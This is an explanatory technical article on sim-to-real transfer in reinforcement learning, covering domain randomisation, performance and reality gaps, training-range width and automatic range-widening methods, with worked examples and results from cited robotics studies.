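# Domain randomisation, robust optimisation and uncertainty-aware control in reinforcement learning

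## What a policy is trained on and how deployment can differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Much of this learning happens outside the environment where the agent will work. A walking robot can fall thousands of times in a simulator without damage, but it then has to cross a real floor that differs from the simulated one in ways nobody has fully measured. Behaviour that earned high reward in training may fail there.

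Engineers have three main strategies for making a single agent perform well despite such a change. Domain randomisation changes the environments the agent trains on, replacing one simulated floor with many whose properties vary at random. Robust optimisation changes the objective, so that an agent scores well in training only if it does well in bad cases. In uncertainty-aware control, the agent estimates where its model of the world is unreliable and avoids those regions or assumes less reward there. These strategies overlap. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort most of the 17 robust algorithms in their software library, *RobustRLlib*, by whether they alter the training data or the learner's objective, and training against an adversary appears in both groups.

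### States, actions and returns

At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$. The agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, and the environment moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. For example, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a robot on a grid that tries to go right succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips upward or downward with probability 0.1 each.

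A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, usually a neural network. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. The action with the highest immediate reward may not lead to the highest return. Bista describes a drone that acts as a flying base station. Hovering over a crowd of users earns a high reward until the battery dies, while a trip to the charger reduces reward now but lets the drone earn more later. Since chance affects the outcome, learning algorithms usually look for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)$.

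A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not help predict what comes next. Whether this assumption holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. For example, a single camera image shows where a robot is but not how fast it is moving, so different outcomes can follow identical images.

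When the sensors don't capture the full state, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP. This adds a set of possible observations and an observation model $O(o \mid s)$, the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$. The agent has to act on its history, or on a summary of it such as a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Friction is a typical hidden quantity, since a camera doesn't measure the floor's grip.

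Environment parameters, such as friction, mass and delay, determine how one version of an environment behaves. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) represents them with a standard formalism, the contextual MDP, which assigns each parameter setting an MDP with its own transitions and rewards. A policy $\pi$ then has an expected return $J(\pi, \xi)$ for each parameter setting $\xi$. But the designer must choose a policy without knowing the real $\xi$, and sometimes without any guarantee that some $\xi$ describes the real environment.

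### Simulators and learned models

Training environments come from two sources. One is a hand-built simulator, in which programmers write the equations of motion and contact but leave some parameters adjustable. Setting these parameters to their best estimates gives the nominal model, and a designer can then vary them around those values. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, counts among these parameters both physical properties, such as mass and friction, and numerical settings, such as the simulator's time step and the tolerance of its equation solver.

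A learned model is a neural network fitted to recorded experience, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can cover things whose physics is hard to write down, such as cloth or granular material, but according to *Physical AI*, its errors are harder to diagnose. Engineers can usually trace an error in a simulator to a wrong parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting, whereas a network's faults are spread across its weights. Learned models are reliable mainly in situations close to their training data, and their errors build up over long predictions. If the data consist of successful demonstrations, the model has few failures to learn from and tends to predict that actions will succeed.

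Simulators and learned models leave a designer uncertain about different things. With a simulator, the designer may not know which parameter values are right, but can vary a parameter such as friction and observe the effect. A learned model usually has no friction parameter to vary, and the uncertainty is about how the environment behaves where data are sparse. This uncertainty is separate from the randomness already present in the transition probabilities. In either case the agent trains on something partly false, and optimisation can make this worse through model exploitation, in which a policy earns its return from the model's errors, for instance by relying on simulated contacts that stick where real ones would slide.

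### The reality gap and the performance gap

How false the training environment is, and how much that costs a given policy, are separate matters. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of transfer from simulation to real robots, give each its own quantity. The reality gap is a difference between two environments. It consists mainly of a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

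$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, p_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and the averages run over situations that arise in the real environment. The performance gap concerns one policy, and compares its expected return in the two places:

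$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested the same five control policies for a low-cost robot arm on 45 table layouts, both in a simulated copy of the set-up and with the physical arm. Every policy did worse in reality, but the drop in success rate ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points, even though the simulator and arm were the same for all five. MolmoAct2 fell from 24% to 16%, and π0.5 fell from 49% to 18%. Part of the drop came from one wrong simulator parameter, the mass of a plastic bin. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily.

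MolmoAct2 had the smallest performance gap of the five but also the lowest success rate on the real arm, so a small gap is not a sufficient goal. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of transfer as minimising $G_{\text{perf}}$, but a robot that never moves would satisfy that objective taken literally, since it fails equally in simulation and in reality. The designer wants a high $J_{\text{real}}$, and the performance gap indicates how far to trust the simulator's estimate of it.

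A large reality gap can leave the performance gap small when the simulator's errors don't affect reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an environment with a television playing static in the background. A model that omits the static is very poor at predicting what comes next, but it gives the exact value of every policy because the agent's reward doesn't depend on the screen. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) turns this idea into a criterion based on the Bellman update, which sets a state's value to its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates, even if they differ in every other respect.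 The performance gap can also stay small because the errors concern situations the policy never enters, or because the policy is insensitive to the errors it does meet, as when a cautious step works on a wide range of floors.

The reverse also happens: a tiny reality gap can ruin a policy. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much the value of one policy can differ between two MDPs. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the best possible version. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and agree in both MDPs, and if the model puts at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the next-state probability in the wrong place at each step, then

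$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy can earn at most 100. An error of 1% per step then allows a performance gap of about 50 (the original lemma allowed 99). A simple example reaches this limit. A simulated robot earns 1 at every step forever, while the real one has a 1% chance at each step of falling, after which it never gets up and earns nothing more. The real robot's expected return is about 50. The small error does this much damage because the fall is permanent and the robot risks it at every step. The lemma gives only an upper bound, though, and the actual gap can be far smaller, as the television example shows.

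A more faithful simulation may transfer worse than a looser one. *Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning* (Dai, Wong and colleagues, 2024) compared robot policies trained in a digital twin, a replica of one real scene, with policies trained in several "digital cousins", scenes with a similar layout and similar handles and drawers but different details. When used in the real scene without further training there (zero-shot transfer), the cousin-trained policies succeeded 90% of the time and the twin-trained ones 25%. These policies imitated scripted demonstrations instead of learning from reward, but the comparison is still relevant. In simulated tests, the cousin-trained policies did better mainly on furniture that neither policy had encountered in training. The real furniture plausibly differed enough from its digital twin to be effectively new to the twin-trained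 policies.

### Four kinds of shift

Whether a strategy helps depends on how the real environment differs from the training environments. Suppose a robot has trained on simulated hard floors with friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.0.

The real floor may have a friction of 0.6, which is inside the trained range. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this kind of shift interpolation. It is the mildest kind, but it is not always safe. If ten parameters are drawn independently and uniformly, all ten fall in the lowest tenth of their ranges about once in ten billion draws, so the agent has effectively never trained in such an environment.

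If the floor is wet and its friction is 0.2, that value lies outside the trained range, which makes this a case of extrapolation. The simulator could have produced such a floor, and a wider training range would have included it.

No friction value makes a simulated hard floor behave like a thick carpet that gives way underfoot. Widening the existing parameter ranges does not help, because none of the parameters represents this effect. Aljalbout and colleagues treat wrong parameter values and unmodelled effects, such as wear and heat, as separate sources of the reality gap. Extrapolation and unmodelled effects are both forms of misspecification, in which the real environment lies outside everything the designer allowed for.

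Finally, an opponent may push the robot, choosing the moment when it stands on one leg. Unlike a gust of wind, this disturbance depends on the policy, because the opponent looks for whatever this particular robot handles worst. The opponent need not touch the floor or the robot's body. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments, also includes disturbances that corrupt what the agent observes or replace its chosen action before the environment carries it out. Robust optimisation often prepares for bad luck by treating nature as if it were an opponent.

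*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also classifies shifts, but by which component changes (the starting states, the observations, the execution of the policy, the transitions or the rewards) and whether it changes before or during deployment. A floor that gets wet halfway through a crossing is harder to handle than one that was wet from the start. In the paper's experiments on small grid worlds, the ranking of three learning algorithms depended on which component had changed. Similarly, in a larger comparison over 273 combinations of disturbance and setting, Chen and colleagues found that the shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. Evidence that a policy is robust to the shifts in a test is therefore only weak evidence that it is robust to others.

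### A robot with three gaits

A small invented case allows a comparison of the strategies on the same numbers. A robot has to cross a floor that is grippy with probability 0.9 and slippery with probability 0.1. It can use a fast, a medium or a slow gait, with these returns:

| Gait | Return on a grippy floor (probability 0.9) | Return on a slippery floor (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −10 |
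| Medium | 8 | 3 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 |

Which gait the robot should use depends on the objective.

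## Domain randomisation and the argument for it

Domain randomisation scores a policy by its average return over many versions of the environment. The designer chooses a training distribution $p(\xi)$ over the environment parameters, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

The outer expectation averages over environments, on top of the averaging over chance within each one.

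Suppose the robot with three gaits is trained on 90% grippy floors and 10% slippery ones, the same proportions as in the real world. The fast gait averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, the medium gait 7.5 and the slow gait 5. Training to maximise the average therefore favours the fast gait, which scores −10 on a slippery floor.

Averaging weights each bad case by its probability, so it gives no protection against bad cases that are rare enough. The fast gait would still have the best average return if its return on slippery floors were −14, or even −190 if only 1% of floors were slippery. With its return there at −10, the medium gait overtakes it only when slippery floors make up more than about 13% of the draws. The loss may also be repeated. If the 10% expresses the designer's uncertainty about one building, and that building's floor is slippery, the robot loses 10 on every crossing.

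### The training loop

Nobody can run a policy in every possible environment, so training estimates the average by sampling. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a set of parameters $\xi_i$ from the training distribution.
2. Set up the simulator with those parameters.
3. Run the current policy for an episode and record the states, actions and rewards.
4. After a batch of $M$ such episodes, adjust the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average return.

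The last step works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{DR}} \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta, \xi_i)$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore optimise this objective, as long as the simulator changes between episodes. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm this way to push a puck to a target. They used batches of 128 episodes and about 100 million simulated steps, which took about eight hours on 100 processor cores. Their policy did not receive the parameters as input, because nobody would know them for the real robot. A second network, used only during training to estimate future returns, did receive them, which made the policy's learning signal less noisy.

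Designers can vary almost anything that has a setting in the simulator. If the policy uses camera images, they typically vary colours, textures, lighting, the camera's position and any irrelevant objects in view. Physical settings include mass, friction, motor strength, the delay between a command and the movement, and sensor noise. Peng and colleagues randomised 95 parameters, including these:

| Quantity | Training range | Redrawn |
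|---|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default | Once per episode |
| Joint damping | 0.2 to 20 times the default | Once per episode |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 | Once per episode |
| Table height | 73 to 77 cm | Once per episode |
| Time between actions | 40 ms plus a random extra, averaging 1 to 8 ms | Every step |
| Sensor noise | Standard deviation 5% of each reading's usual spread | Every step |

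The simulator draws an arm's mass once per task because the real mass stays constant, but it redraws delays and sensor errors during the task because they fluctuate. This timing also affects what the policy learns. If the simulator redrew friction at every time step, high and low values would largely cancel out within each crossing, and the robot would never practise on a floor that stays slippery. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* that, for linear systems, independent draws at each time step give robustness mainly in an average sense.

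Redrawing physical properties during an episode can also break the simulation. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues give the example of stacked cubes that change size while their positions stay fixed. The cubes then overlap or lose contact, which creates movement unrelated to the task. The usual practice is to draw the properties once per episode, though Muratore and colleagues note that this has no rigorous theoretical justification.

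### Early results

Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomisation to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot. The method became popular after researchers applied it to deep neural networks in 2016 and 2017.

Sadeghi and Levine (2016, *CAD2RL*) trained a drone to fly indoors using single images from an ordinary camera. They built nine simulated training hallways and randomised the textures, lighting and furniture, without trying to make the images realistic. A network scored each possible flight direction by how well the drone would avoid obstacles. The drone collided 6 times in 164 metres in one university building and 4 times in 55 metres in another. A simpler controller, which predicted only whether the next metre was free, collided 13 and 7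 times over similar distances. Both controllers had trained on randomised images, so this comparison measures the benefit of reinforcement learning, not of randomisation.

To test randomisation itself, Sadeghi and Levine had networks mark free space in 620 real images. The network trained on randomised hallways beat those trained with fixed textures and lighting. It also beat one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway in one of the buildings shown in the test images.

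Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) named the method in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* and applied it to a task requiring more precision. They trained an object detector to estimate an object's position on a table from one image. The training images were simulated and labelled, with random lights, camera positions and irrelevant objects, and with surfaces in plain colours, gradients or checks. The detector's average error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation and about 1.5 cm on real images, which was accurate enough for a robot with conventional motion-planning software to grasp the target in 38 of 40 trials. When the training scenes contained no irrelevant objects, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

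Peng and colleagues then applied randomisation to physics. Their policy pushed the puck to its target in 89% of 28 real trials, while a policy trained without randomisation failed all 10 of its trials. However, only the successful policy had a memory of earlier steps. A memoryless policy trained with randomisation, which is a fairer comparison with the one that failed, succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. Peng and colleagues also retrained the full policy with one quantity held fixed at a time. Success fell to 64% with fixed arm masses and 48% with fixed puck friction, but to 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. The trials were few, but randomising the time between actions and adding sensor noise seem to have mattered more than randomising mass.

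Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged walking, champion-level drone racing and dexterous robot hands among the later successes of domain randomisation. One such hand solved a Rubik's cube after training with randomisation ranges that widened automatically.

### Three premises

The argument for expecting a randomised policy to transfer has three premises:

1. The real environment resembles some draw from the training distribution.
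2. A single policy can do well across the draws.
3. Training finds that policy.

It is not obvious how closely the simulation must resemble reality. Tobin and colleagues hoped that reality "may appear to the model as just another variation". In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state this as a formal aim that every observation possible in reality should also be possible under the training distribution. Yet Tobin and colleagues succeeded with checked and plain-coloured surfaces that look nothing like a real room. Varying the surfaces probably worked because it made texture useless as a clue, so the network had to rely on shape. In another test, Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the real puck, which changed how it slid in ways the simulator did not model. The policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

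The simulation can also differ from reality in ways that more random textures would not fix. Sadeghi and Levine's drone flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway. The training hallways had contained no such surface. Less visible omissions matter too. For instance, simulators rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage weakens a robot's motors.

Whether one policy can handle all the draws depends on how much they differ. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced a pole while its mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with this variation, a policy trained on varied drones earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for one trained on a fixed drone. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns, however, that a policy trained on widely different dynamics may be overcautious even on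 the nominal robot, which is a serious drawback in tasks that need fast, accurate movement.

Sometimes no common policy exists at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a minimal example:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad a = 1.1 \ \text{or} \ a = -1.1$$

The controller chooses $u_t$ to keep $x_t$ near zero. Without control, any deviation grows by 10% per step. A linear controller without memory sets $u_t = k x_t$, which multiplies the deviation by $a + k$ at each step, so $a + k$ must lie between −1 and 1. This requires a $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1 for $a = 1.1$, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for $a = -1.1$. Each system is easy to control on its own, but no single $k$ works for both. A controller that remembers the previous state can stabilise both, for example with $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$. Whether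 the second premise holds therefore depends on what information the policy has, as well as on the range of environments.

Training may fail to find a good common policy even when one exists. Tobin and colleagues found that their detector could get stuck predicting the centre of the table for every object, and that using a tenth of the standard learning rate helped avoid this.

Proofs that training succeeds exist mainly for linear systems with quadratic costs, and they need strong assumptions. Fujinami and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent finds the best controller for a sample of systems if the systems are similar enough and the initial controller already stabilises all of them at a reasonable cost. To be similar enough, the matrices describing any two systems may differ by at most about two millionths. Gradient descent may well work far beyond that limit, but the proof does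 not cover ranges close to those Peng and colleagues used. The condition on the initial controller also matters in practice, because if the controller fails to stabilise even one sampled system, the average cost is infinite and there is no gradient to follow. Fujinami and colleagues get around this by discounting future costs heavily at first and then gradually reducing the discount.

In the three-gait example, domain randomisation fails if the real floor is slippery, and a better optimiser would not fix this. Training includes slippery floors, and the medium gait earns a positive return on both kinds of floor, so a policy that copes with both exists. Training still selects the fast gait because its average return is higher.

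*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that policies for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Laikago, transferred across several gaits and speeds without any randomisation of the physics. With certain other design choices, policies failed to transfer even with randomisation. The paper recommends randomising only where tests between different simulators show a need for it.

### Which variations help most

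Most successful systems randomise many things at once, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Jin and colleagues separated the contributions in more than 10,000 trials on a physical robot. They used a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. For each of five tabletop tasks, such as pressing a bell or stacking two bowls, the model learned to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations, with no real data.

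They varied five factors, drawing each once per episode: background textures, lighting, irrelevant objects on the table, the camera's position (by up to 1 cm) and the table's height (by up to 3 cm). Averaged over the five tasks, the success rates on the real robot were:

| Varied in training | Real success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
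| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34% |
| All five | 38% |

Small changes in geometry helped more than large changes in appearance. If the table always has the same height, a model can learn to lower the gripper to the same level every time. When the height varies, it has to judge the level from the image. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between vision and movement. The ranking may not hold for other ranges, since there is no common scale for comparing 3 cm of table height with a new wallpaper. It also excludes mass and friction, which they did not randomise. The results are averages, and success varied widely between tasks. With all five factors varied, the robot stacked the bowls in 63% of trials but hit a block with a hammer in only 12%.

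Jin and colleagues then redrew some factors at every frame instead of once per episode. Average real-world success rose from 21% to 27% for camera position and from 15% to 21% for background, but only from 13% to 14% for lighting. They kept the table height and irrelevant objects fixed within each episode because changing them would have disrupted the task. One likely reason for the gain is that drawing at every frame gives thousands of backgrounds per task, whereas drawing once per episode gives at most 100 with 100 demonstrations. Tobin and colleagues had found that their detector became much less accurate with fewer than 1,000 textures.

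More realistic images also improved transfer, although the benefit levelled off at medium rendering quality. Realistic physics mattered less than image quality, even when Jin and colleagues tested a simulator with almost no gravity or friction.

Finally, they added reinforcement learning in simulation to a slightly modified version of the model. Training in a simulator without variation raised the average real-world success rate from 6% to 33%, close to the 38% the original model had reached by imitating demonstrations in which all five factors varied. With varied scenes during training, the success rate reached 43%.

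## How wide the training range should be

In the experiments by Peng and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, a person had to pick the range of each randomised parameter. If the range is too narrow, the real environment may fall outside it. If it is too wide, the policy spends much of its training on environments it will never encounter, and may learn behaviour that suits those environments but works less well in the real one.

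Both problems appear with the three gaits if the designer doesn't know how common slippery floors are. Training only on grippy floors selects the fast gait, which returns −10 on every slippery floor. Training on an even mix selects the medium gait, which averages 5.5 in that mix, against 5 for the slow gait and 0 for the fast one. In the real world, where 10% of floors are slippery, the medium gait averages only 0.5 less than the fast one and its return is never negative, so exaggerating the danger a little is worthwhile. But once slippery floors make up more than 60% of the draws, training selects the slow gait, which is too cautious for the real world because it earns 5 on any floor, while the fast gait averages 8 there.

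### What a wide range costs

A wide range can include tasks that have no solution. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a robot arm to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. When they randomised the peg, the rope and the hole widely, many sampled tasks had a peg too big for the hole or a rope too short to reach it.

Even when the task is solvable for every sampled value, the policy may not learn it in the time available. In another simulated task, an arm had to open a drawer while the cabinet's sideways position varied. The arm learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation of the position was 2 cm. With larger values, up to 10 cm, it reached the handle but never pulled the drawer open. The wider range made the task harder, but the policy had the same 200 rounds of training. It didn't lack information, because it received the handle's position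 as an input.

Wider ranges also spread the training data more thinly. If a designer doubles the ranges of ten independent, uniformly drawn parameters, the density of draws around the real values falls by a factor of 1,024. *Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if almost no draws land near it. Independent draws can also produce implausible combinations, such as a heavy arm segment with almost no inertia, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that policies can learn the wrong lessons from these.

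Sometimes an intermediate range works best. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.27 m/s with wide ones and 0.20 m/s with ranges in between. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

### Optimism from a finite sample

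The score at the end of training tends to be too high, because the optimiser has tuned the policy to the particular environments it drew. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. For $n$ sampled environments it is

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \xi_i)\Big] - \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

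The first term is the best score on a sample, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best score any policy can achieve over the whole training distribution.

Suppose the designer draws one floor from the real mix and picks the gait that scores best on it. Nine times in ten the floor is grippy and the fast gait scores best, with 10. Otherwise the slow gait scores best, with 5. The winning score averages 9.5, but the best true average of any gait is 8, so the bias is 1.5. The bias falls to 1.14 with two floors and 0.39 with ten.

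The bias is never negative, because on any sample the winning policy scores at least as well as the truly best policy, whose sample score is correct on average. The bias also cannot grow as $n$ increases, since a larger sample makes a policy less likely to win through lucky draws. Training that draws new environments for every batch soon uses thousands of them, which should keep the bias small. The bias matters more when the designer reuses a small fixed set of environments, and a wide range needs a larger set to represent it.

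Muratore and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for when to stop training. They train a candidate policy on one sample of environments. Starting from the candidate, they then train several reference policies, each on a fresh sample, and measure how much better each reference policy does than the candidate on that sample. If an upper confidence bound on the average advantage is below a chosen threshold, training stops. Otherwise it starts again with more environments. Much of the simulation goes into reference policies that are used only for this comparison.

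The experiments used a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on the nominal model alone solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in every pole trial and all but two ball trials. Policies trained with randomisation transferred in most cases. But the stopping rule only covers new draws from the same distribution, so a policy with no bias on hard floors could still fall over on a carpet.

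### Ranges that widen with success

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a project at the AI company OpenAI, let the policy's own progress set the ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot, so every range has zero width. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter at random, and either the lower or the upper end of its range.
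2. Fix the parameter at that end and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many successes it achieves.
4. Once enough results have accumulated for that end, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

Between these tests, the policy trains on environments drawn from the full current ranges. The designer still chooses which parameters to vary and what performance is good enough, but no longer chooses the ranges.

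Akkaya and colleagues first tried this on a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. They ran each policy 500 times in simulation and 10 times on the robot:

| Policy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
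| Same policy, rerun in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Manual ranges, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies trained for 14 days, which had the same network and computing power. They scored about the same in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did five times as well on the robot. The simulated test used the manual ranges, so the manual policy's score of 42.5 came from conditions it had trained on. By Akkaya and colleagues' measure, the automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide as the manual ones, on geometric average.

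Each average comes from ten trials, with standard errors of 1.1 for the manual policy and 3.6 for the automatic one, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 32.0 result is harder to interpret because that policy had wider ranges and also much more training on more computers.

The earlier policy was unchanged in the rerun, yet its average fell from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because the hand and the rest of the set-up had changed in the meantime. That drop is larger than the advantage of automatic ranges over manual ones, so scores from different dates or laboratories are not comparable.

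For the Rubik's cube, software worked out the moves and the hand had to carry them out. To save work, the trials ran in reverse, so the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which took 43 turns and flips in a row. The best policy completed the full scramble in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. It got the angles of the faces from sensors inside the cube, and with cameras alone it never completed the scramble. Training for this task took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

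The vision network, which estimated the cube's orientation from camera images, depended even more on randomisation. Without it, the average error was 4.0 degrees on simulated images and 128.8 degrees on real ones. With manual ranges, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. Automatic ranges reduced the real error only slightly, to 7.5 degrees.

Automatic ranges help partly because training starts with easy conditions. Akkaya and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges, using several of the widths that the automatic method had reached. Training took longer on wider fixed ranges, and the run with gradually widening ranges reached a high score in simulation sooner than any run with a fixed range.

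### A robot dog that needed no randomisation

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie and colleagues report that their four-legged robot, the Laikago, could do without randomised physics. Simulated tests help to explain why. A trotting policy trained on the nominal model alone stayed upright with 9 kg of extra weight and with delays of up to 17 milliseconds. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the real delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the policy already tolerated more error than the simulator was likely to contain.

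Randomising mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay did not fix the failures caused by two other design choices. Without an estimate of the body's velocity as an input, the robot often fell sideways. With motor controllers that held each joint stiffly to its target angle, it moved rigidly and sometimes kicked backwards when a foot touched the ground later than expected. In simulation, randomisation reduced the extra weight that the version without the velocity estimate could carry from 18 to 9 kg.

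In the version that worked, randomisation also reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. But when Xie and colleagues randomised only the delay, by up to 20 milliseconds, the longest delay the robot could handle rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds in both settings.

The two projects differed in memory, computing power and task, any of which might explain why they disagree about wide ranges.

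The quadruped probably managed without randomisation because its body is rigid and well measured, and trotting tolerates some error. A Rubik's cube, by contrast, has 26 outer pieces that rub, flex and lock, and Akkaya and colleagues saw no way to simulate it accurately. Xie and colleagues expect a larger reality gap for running and jumping.

A lack of memory may explain why a wider training range made the quadruped slower. Its policy was a small network with no memory, so it had to choose movements that were acceptable for every delay and mass in the range. The hand's policy could remember how the block had responded so far and adjust. Computing power alone is a weaker explanation, because the hand's manual policy had as much as the automatic one and still failed on the robot. Computing power probably does limit how wide a range a policy can master, since the quadruped's training took 6 to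 8 hours on one graphics processor. Neither project trained policies with and without memory on the same ranges, so the memory explanation is plausible but untested.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a case similar to the quadruped's. Randomising the strength of the motors' response brought no clear benefit on real trails. In simulation, policies trained without randomisation performed about the same as those trained with it, though they were slightly slower.

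### Widening as far as success allows

Automatic domain randomisation moves one end of one range at a time, which is slow when there are many parameters. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, adjust all the ranges together. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the most varied training distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(p_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{success} \mid \pi, p_\phi) \ge \alpha$$

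Here $\phi$ stands for the settings that determine the training distribution $p_\phi$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is that distribution's entropy, a measure of spread that is highest when all parameter values are equally likely. The designer defines success, for example as pushing a box to within 3 cm of a target, and chooses the required success rate $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in the main experiments.

In each round, DORAEMON first trains the policy as usual on a batch of episodes. It then reuses those episodes to estimate the success rate under a slightly different distribution, giving more weight to episodes whose parameters the new distribution would produce more often. Among the distributions close to the current one, it picks the one with the highest entropy that still meets the required success rate. If the policy already falls short of that rate, DORAEMON moves to a nearby distribution on which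 the policy succeeds more often.

In the three-gait example, the training distribution has the highest entropy when half the floors are slippery. If a return of at least 3 counts as success, the medium gait succeeds on every floor, so the distribution can reach that even mix, where training selects the medium gait.

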